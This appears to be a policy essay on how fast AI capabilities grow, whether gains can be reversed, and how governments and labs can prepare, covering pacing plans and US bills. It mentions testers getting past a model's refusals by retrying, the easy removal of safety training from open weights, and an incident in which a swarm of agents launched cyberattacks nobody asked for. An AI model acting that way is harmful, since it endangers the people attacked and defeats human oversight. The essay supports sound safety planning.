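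AI also moves much more slowly than covid did. Ten doublings took about a month in March 2020, but they take more than three years at AI's rate of one every four months. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, therefore expects there to be time to adjust. He also objects that covid cases followed a logistic curve, because a virus runs out of people to infect. That limit was clear from the start, since there are only about eight billion people, but nobody knows where AI's limit is, and Coogan thinks AI has plenty of room to grow. He expects society to experience its effects as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks between them.

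#### Harm that waits for adoption

The critics' best point is that companies have to decide to use AI, whereas a virus spreads without anyone's consent. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, grants that the models are improving fast but describes how slowly organisations adopt them. Morgan Stanley began testing an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished rolling it out in 2023. In a 2026 survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, 56% of companies investing in AI had seen no return, and only 12% had both gained revenue and cut costs. Coogan adds that some work is far removed from software, such as surgery, where patients will still want the surgeon to hold the knife.

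Shumer partly agrees, writing that the effects will take time to spread through the economy and that regulation and legal liability will protect some jobs for a while. He and Weeks disagree mostly about how long this will take, and her figures are better evidence on that question than his experience of building apps. But her figures describe the past, so they are weak evidence of how companies will respond to models that can do much more.

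Some harms do not depend on wide adoption. In the same discussion, Altman gave the example of a power plant running software that nobody has understood for 20 years and nobody can patch. A single attacker with a capable model could threaten it, even if the plant's owner never uses AI. He said restrictions by the leading developers would not be enough, because openly available models would soon have similar skills. A handful of companies can also speed up AI research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment will come suddenly, but a poor reason to doubt sudden danger from hacking or faster AI development.

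#### Will there be a March 2020 for AI?

Patel doubts that the public will suddenly start paying attention to AI, as it did to Covid in March 2020, though proponents usually assume it will. Everyone had to change their behavior from the first day of lockdown, whereas the average citizen might not have to do anything differently at first, even if AI becomes very advanced. He points to driverless cars, which caused great excitement years before they worked and much less once they were on the road. If he is right, there may never be a few weeks when every government gives AI its full attention, and a plan that relies on such a moment could fail.

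Critics also object to the comparison's effect on debate. Weeks argues that it makes any scepticism feel like dangerous denial, because readers remember being wrong about covid. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accept that AI can do complex, time-consuming work at record speed, but call the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Comparing every doubter to someone who dismissed the pandemic gives readers no way to tell good objections from bad ones.

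### What being unprepared meant in 2020

Scientists had predicted a virus of this kind for years, and Bill Gates had given a widely watched talk about the danger, but the United States lacked the means to act on these warnings quickly.

The most damaging early failure was in testing. Patel recounts that the CDC insisted on making its own test and then contaminated it, while the Food and Drug Administration forbade private laboratories to make theirs. By the time tests were widely available, the virus had spread too far for officials to trace it. South Korea had committed in advance to buying tests. Shefrin reports that by mid-September 2020, covid had killed 592 people per million in the United States and 7 per million in South Korea. The countries differed in many other ways, so testing explains only part of the gap.

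Political decisions were also slow. Two months passed between the national security adviser's warning on 28 January and the briefing on 29 March at which the White House accepted that about 2.2 million Americans could die without containment. About a week before that briefing, Trump was still suggesting that the economy might fully reopen by Easter. The crisis also exposed weaknesses outside medicine. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said at the April event that most people had not realised how much they depended on supply chains.

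Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop vaccines quickly, was the great success. Patel traces it to work in 2004 by the economist Michael Kremer and a co-author, who explained how governments could remove the commercial risk of developing vaccines by promising to buy them. The idea was ready 16 years before it was needed, but nobody had prepared for delivering the vaccines in the same way. At one point California could confirm that only about 25% of its doses had been given.

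MacAskill expects the same weakness with AI, because human decisions do not speed up when technology does. If events had moved ten times as fast in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, thought the government would probably have acted more aggressively if it had had only a day to decide.

This lesson carries over even though the curves differ, because it depends on how long preparation takes compared with how fast the problem grows. At covid's pace in March 2020, a 27-day delay allowed nine doublings. The same delay hardly matters for a time horizon that doubles every four months, but a law or a new testing laboratory that takes three years to set up also arrives nine doublings late. Slower growth does give the extra time that Coogan expects, but slow institutions can use up all of it.

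## Whether capability gains can be reversed

Several writers think AI capability gains only accumulate. A country that responded late to covid could still bring infections down, but they think a late response to AI could not undo the gains already made. Developers publish their methods or fail to keep them secret, and nobody can take back a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once they are public. Reproducing a given ability gets cheaper every year, and if one developer stops, a rival takes its place.

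Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity invents roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides, so bans only cause delay. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions, such as the method of smelting aluminium that an American and a Frenchman discovered independently in 1886. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

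They also answer two common counterexamples. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning offers no quick advantage to whoever develops it. They think nobody can forgo a technology that gives quick and overwhelming advantages. This claim is hard to test, because they can say that any technology nobody has built yet is only delayed. They also have a stake in the answer, since their company, Mechanize, wants to automate whole jobs.

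People might lose gains in AI capability that they have already made. They could lose the knowledge of how to build AI systems or the existing systems themselves, the public could lose access to those systems, or the pace of improvement could slow.

### How soon abilities become public

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer then permanently loses those options. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on some hacking tasks by trying a few more times.

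The best open-weight models are roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a fixed index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

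Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026, and by six to seven months on hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates would understate the lag.

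In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips and American companies are guarding their models' outputs more closely. A longer lag gives people more time to prepare for each new ability, but it doesn't take back any ability that is already public. In October, Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

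### What it costs to catch up

Better algorithms and chips raise effective compute and also cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability, by a factor of about four a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $250 million next year and $15 million in three years. The three-year figure could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million because the rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. These estimates assume that whoever trains the later model knows the best current methods.

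Running costs seem to fall faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI, but the size of the drop varies widely in AISI's comparisons. V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the tasks both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, only about 2.5 times as much. These are advertised prices, so they partly reflect how much profit each company wants to make.

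Costs can rise for a while when chips are scarce, but the increase in chip rental prices in early 2026 offset only a few months of the usual decline in costs.

### Whether rivals fill the gap

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to its Fable 5 model for people who were not US nationals. About a month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Moonshot then published the weights. But K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. In a joint British and American test, CAISI reports, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5.

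Followers may also depend on the leader. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best outputs, a practice known as distillation. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. If Kratsios is right, K3 is weaker evidence that rivals would keep advancing without the leader, because they can't distill a model that hasn't been built.

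### Removing one ability from a model

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to hackers by removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reports the predecessor's score as 33%.

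The filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points by which the score would otherwise have risen, or about a sixth. That may understate its effect, because each point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. The share removed is about 27% if the gain is measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, as in item response theory. On either scale, the new model is far better at hacking than the old one.

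Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a company that preserves a model's programming skill will probably preserve much of its hacking skill too. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to IT之家, so the new model started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

Moonshot says it does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro stayed below that frontier, scoring 74.7% on the public test ExploitBench, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI had rated the best open-weight model for hacking in October, scored 54.4%. Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro probably raised the level of hacking ability that anyone can download.

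The licence lets users modify the model and pass it on (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so someone with the right data could try to train the missing skill back in. Filtering was still worthwhile because it made the new model less dangerous than it would have been, but it did not take away anything that hackers could already do with K3.

### Could people forget how to build AI?

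*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the idea that nobody can uninvent a technology. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they can pass on only by working together. Explicit knowledge lasts as long as the documents do, but tacit knowledge disappears if everyone who has it dies without training a successor.

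"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and on the history of how the bomb spread. The Manhattan Project's physicists badly underestimated the work of building it (MacKenzie, 1996, *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article). In 1942 they knew the basic idea of the bomb, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

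The Soviet Union set out to copy the American bomb from a spy's detailed description. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, say that this took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, but Soviet engineers also had to develop the practical skills themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design work stopped for about two generations, a country that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

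MacKenzie and Spinardi limit this claim because later builders would know that a bomb is possible, could learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler design. They therefore think that uninvention also requires control of plutonium and enriched uranium, and governments that no longer want the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

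AI developers have tacit knowledge too. Moonshot published K3's weights, its code and some of its training software, but not the training data, so nobody could reproduce the model from scratch, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Anthropic's worry that METR's full report would help competitors also implies that some important methods remain private. If every leading laboratory closed and its staff did other work for decades, their successors would probably have to relearn a lot.

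However, Soviet engineers needed four years to turn their documents into a bomb, whereas a copy of a model's weights is already the finished product. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro needs only suitable computers and the skill to run it, which is much more common than the skill to train it. AI agents also do a growing share of AI research, so some of the researchers' know-how now exists in files that people can copy. The loss of tacit knowledge could prevent people from building better models after a very long break, but it would have little effect on models that already exist.

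### Withheld models and scarce chips

Public access to closed models can shrink, and it already has in a small way. Some of the older models that METR wanted to retest in January 2026 were no longer available. Users lost little, because newer models were better at the same tasks.

Companies also withhold new models from the public. Anthropic's staff could use the unreleased models covered by METR's assessment, so those models could still speed up research. If open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months later, withholding a model delays public access to that level of capability by about that long. AISI sees this delay as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

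Dependence on a few chip makers and data centres is a more serious weakness in the argument, because weights are useless without hardware. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed version needs about 18 chips. If a war or an earthquake destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, companies could not replace chips that wore out, and the amount of work AI does could fall for years. A government could cause a similar fall sooner by closing data centres.

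Smaller models would be harder to shut down. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The weights would also survive on disks, so the lost capability would return as soon as people had enough chips again.

American export controls are a mild test of how chip scarcity affects AI development. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But scarcity also gives developers a reason to use compute more efficiently. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company could not simply add more compute, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". Moonshot says K3's new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. Chip controls can therefore slow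 a developer while also leading it to find better methods, which will remain useful if chips become plentiful.

### Progress can stop without going backwards

AI progress can slow down much more easily than AI can lose capabilities it already has. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists bottlenecks and physical and financial limits among the things that could slow progress.

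Progress in AI has slowed badly before, in periods called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's results in a report for a British research council, and Britain then cut its funding for AI research. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Many companies also abandoned their expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, partly because the rules were expensive to keep up to date.

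Some working systems disappeared in these slumps, but the methods survived. In 1986, shortly before the second slump, researchers popularised backpropagation, a way of working out how to adjust the connections in a neural network. Developers still use it to train models. Chess programs kept improving too, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Another AI winter could start with a loss of confidence. MacKenzie argues that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because companies invested on the assumption that it would hold. AI developers similarly depend on outside investors, who would stop funding bigger training runs if they no longer expected large gains. Some developers might fail and their closed models might go offline, but people would still have every open-weight model they had downloaded.

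The argument that capability gains only accumulate is strong for published weights and widely known methods. It is weaker for closed models and for anything that needs a large data centre, and it does not hold for the pace of progress, which can slow. Forecasters should not treat a steep trend as permanent or expect a slowdown to undo earlier gains.

The difficulty of reversing capability gains matters most to anyone who plans to wait for clearer evidence before acting. Even if a law that arrives nine doublings late stops all frontier development that day, the models built in the meantime will still exist. If time horizons double every four months and open-weight models are six months behind, people can already download models with about a third of the frontier's time horizon. Unless the law also covers developers behind the frontier, they can keep closing the gap after the leaders stop.

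## Preparing when the pace is uncertain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company helped pass an AI transparency law in Illinois in early 2026. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the independent audits that Illinois requires begin in 2028. The lead time, or delay between choosing a measure and having it work, is about two years in this case. When lead times are that long, planners have to commit before they know which projection is right.

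### One decision, three projections

Suppose a planner wants a measure in place before models reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The best starting point is still METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | Reaches 2,000 hours | Latest start for a two-year measure |
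|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 hours | May 2030 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | 64 hours | August 2028 | August 2026 |
| 2 months | 256 hours | June 2027 | June 2025 |

A two-year measure begun in December 2026 would be ready in December 2028. That is 17 months early on the first projection, 4 months late on the second and 18 months late on the third.

Time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months on average since 2019. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the more recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A two-month doubling time is more speculative. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would become two.

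The planner can weight each projection by how likely it seems. The weights in this table are only illustrations.

| Weights on 7, 4 and 2 months | Chance of being ready in time | Average months late | Average months late if begun a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 60% | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 35%, 45%, 20% | 35% | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 20% | 8.8 | 18.4 |

Waiting a year more than doubles the average time without protection in every row, but it does not change the chance of being ready in time. With or without the delay, the measure would be early on the seven-month projection and late on the other two. A planner who looked only at that chance might wrongly conclude that there was no hurry.

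Shortening the lead time helps more. If the measure took 18 months instead of 24, it would be ready in June 2028, before the four-month projection reaches 2,000 hours. The chance of having it ready in time would rise to 90%, 80% and 60% in the three rows. The jump is this large partly because the example allows only three exact rates. Across METR's interval for Mythos, from 8.5 to 55 hours, the four-month date could fall anywhere from January to late 2028.

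The forecast date also depends on the tasks used to measure the horizon. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50% horizon was a little over two hours in October and was doubling about every five months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, and the planner would have about two years to spare. Programs can check whether a hack has succeeded, so a planner worried about hacking should give more weight to the earlier dates than one worried about AI replacing whole research teams.

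### When is it worse to be late?

Let C be the cost of starting a year too soon, L the harm from an extra year without the measure, and p the chance that waiting a year leads to that extra year. Starting now is the better bet if

p × L > C

In the three rows of weights, p is 40%, 65% and 80%. If the harm would be 20 times the cost, all three planners should start now, and so should anyone who puts p above 5%. If the harm would be smaller than the cost, all three should wait. They disagree about what to do only when the harm is between 1.25 and 2.5 times the cost, so resolving an argument about doubling times may not change the decision.

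Acting late is usually worse than acting early when the harm can't be undone, as with a dangerous model whose weights are already public. The reverse is true when the measure is expensive, hard to withdraw or likely to need redesigning once people understand the problem better.

Cheap, reversible steps come first because they make C small. Suppose a two-year programme spends its first six months hiring specialists and drafting tests, at 5% of the total cost. The planner can pay for that now and decide on the rest in June 2027 without moving the December 2028 date. Stopping then would waste only the 5%.

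Better measurement is another inexpensive step. The three projections differ sevenfold for December 2026, but researchers cannot use METR's tasks to distinguish between them. Lee estimates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, so three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000. That excludes the cost of designing the tasks, but it is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that companies are spending on data centres.

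Some steps can be taken much faster than a law can be passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers can also stop a training run immediately. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express).

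### The costs of a false alarm

Slowing AI development also delays its benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the timetable, a needless one-year delay would mean that people die whom AI could have saved, and nobody could reverse that either. This is a strong argument against a long pause based on weak evidence, but a much weaker one against audits or better tests, which need not delay anything.

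Acting early also achieves little if nobody knows how to use the time. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the pause made little sense because 2023 models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

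A rule can also outlast the conditions it was written for. The investor David Sacks objects to a draft bill from Anthropic that treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The trend in chip prices supports this prediction. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did the year before, so the price of a training run that size falls by about a third a year and by 90% in under six years. Legislators could avoid this problem by having a regulator update the threshold.

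Other critics object that this gives the regulator more power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading companies to shape the rules and keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports one of the bills in Congress, prefers competing private verifiers to detailed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work."

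### Warning signs agreed in advance

A government or company that doesn't want to rely on one projection can choose a measurement now and agree what it will do when the result passes a threshold. This works only if the threshold is far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to act. If the response takes two years to set up, and testing and publishing take another three months, models have to cross the threshold at least 27 months before they reach 2,000 hours. With seven-month doublings, the threshold would be about 140 hours. With four-month doublings it would be 19 hours, and with two-month doublings about 10 minutes, which models passed long ago. A fixed threshold therefore depends on an implicit assumption about the pace, so it makes sense to monitor the pace as well.

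Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress Into Their Responsible Scaling Policies?* gives a further reason to watch for acceleration. Some of the most extreme risks may arise only after AI has greatly sped up AI research, when fast progress would make them harder to manage.

A usable warning sign needs a test that the newest models have not saturated. At one point all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and according to a post relayed by wunan, they offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. The measurement error also has to be small compared with the change that matters. Outsiders should be able to check the result, and the agreed response should be specific enough that people can't negotiate it after the warning sign appears.

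Anthropic's policy threshold for "dramatic acceleration" shows how hard it is to prepare when the pace is uncertain. In May 2026 METR criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI had fully automated it. Zvi notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR released its November assessment about six weeks later, and Cotra read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

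Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, still finds the size of the speed-up hard to determine. According to KSL, he thinks METR's work shows why outside evaluators are a good idea. His uncertainty about the speed-up is reasonable, but it is a problem for a policy that depends on its size.

Suppose the threshold is a twofold speed-up, and every estimate has the same proportional error as METR's estimate of 2, which had a range of 1.3 to 3. If the company acts only when the whole range is above 2, it won't act until the central estimate reaches about 3.1. If it acts as soon as the range includes 2, it will act when the central estimate reaches 1.33. The company has to specify in its policy, in advance, which rule it will use. Otherwise it can pass the threshold and debate the evidence for months without violating the policy.

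### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level. In September 2026 Amodei argued that the whole industry should do this. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. In it, a swarm of agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

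His plan has three steps. Companies first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, so that the evaluators can verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

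Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. In the planner's example, one extra year would be enough to have the measure ready under the four-month projection, but the planner would need 18 extra months under the two-month projection.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival developers, supported the September essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

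On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

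A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of AI-assisted models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. If each generation doubled the time horizon, a 60-day wait would still permit the fastest of the three projections, although training time would slow progress further. The rule would keep the gaps between generations from shrinking towards zero, but progress could still speed up well beyond today's pace. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes a similar criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026).

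Embedded evaluators have started work, but Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Researchers at the AI Futures Project argue more fundamentally that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could give companies official permission to continue dangerously.

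Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI doubts Anthropic's commitment because of the draft bill it offered Congress in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" at the time, though weaker than a rival bill. By the end of November he was arguing that it did none of what Amodei's essay recommends. A power the government can use only when harm is imminent is useful in an emergency, but it leaves no time for measures that take months to prepare.

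### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, and promise not to go below it until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit.

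The planner would not need to guess a date under this system. If the safety research took longer than expected, developers would hold back the models until it was done. Developers can also track loss whether people or AI did the research.

However, Pachocki acknowledges that loss is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from written reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make large gains through reinforcement learning. The proposal's "other measurements" are as important as the loss figure, and the proposal works only if every leading developer takes part.

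### The bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would put a limit on the pace of AI development into law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally.

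Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should show they have prepared properly before their systems are widely used. Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further by permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist.

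None of these bills was law on 4 December 2026. Developers were still working under a voluntary September accord with Trump, though it left room for future regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

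Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might take effect too late. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, which is early enough on the seven-month projection but too late on the other two.
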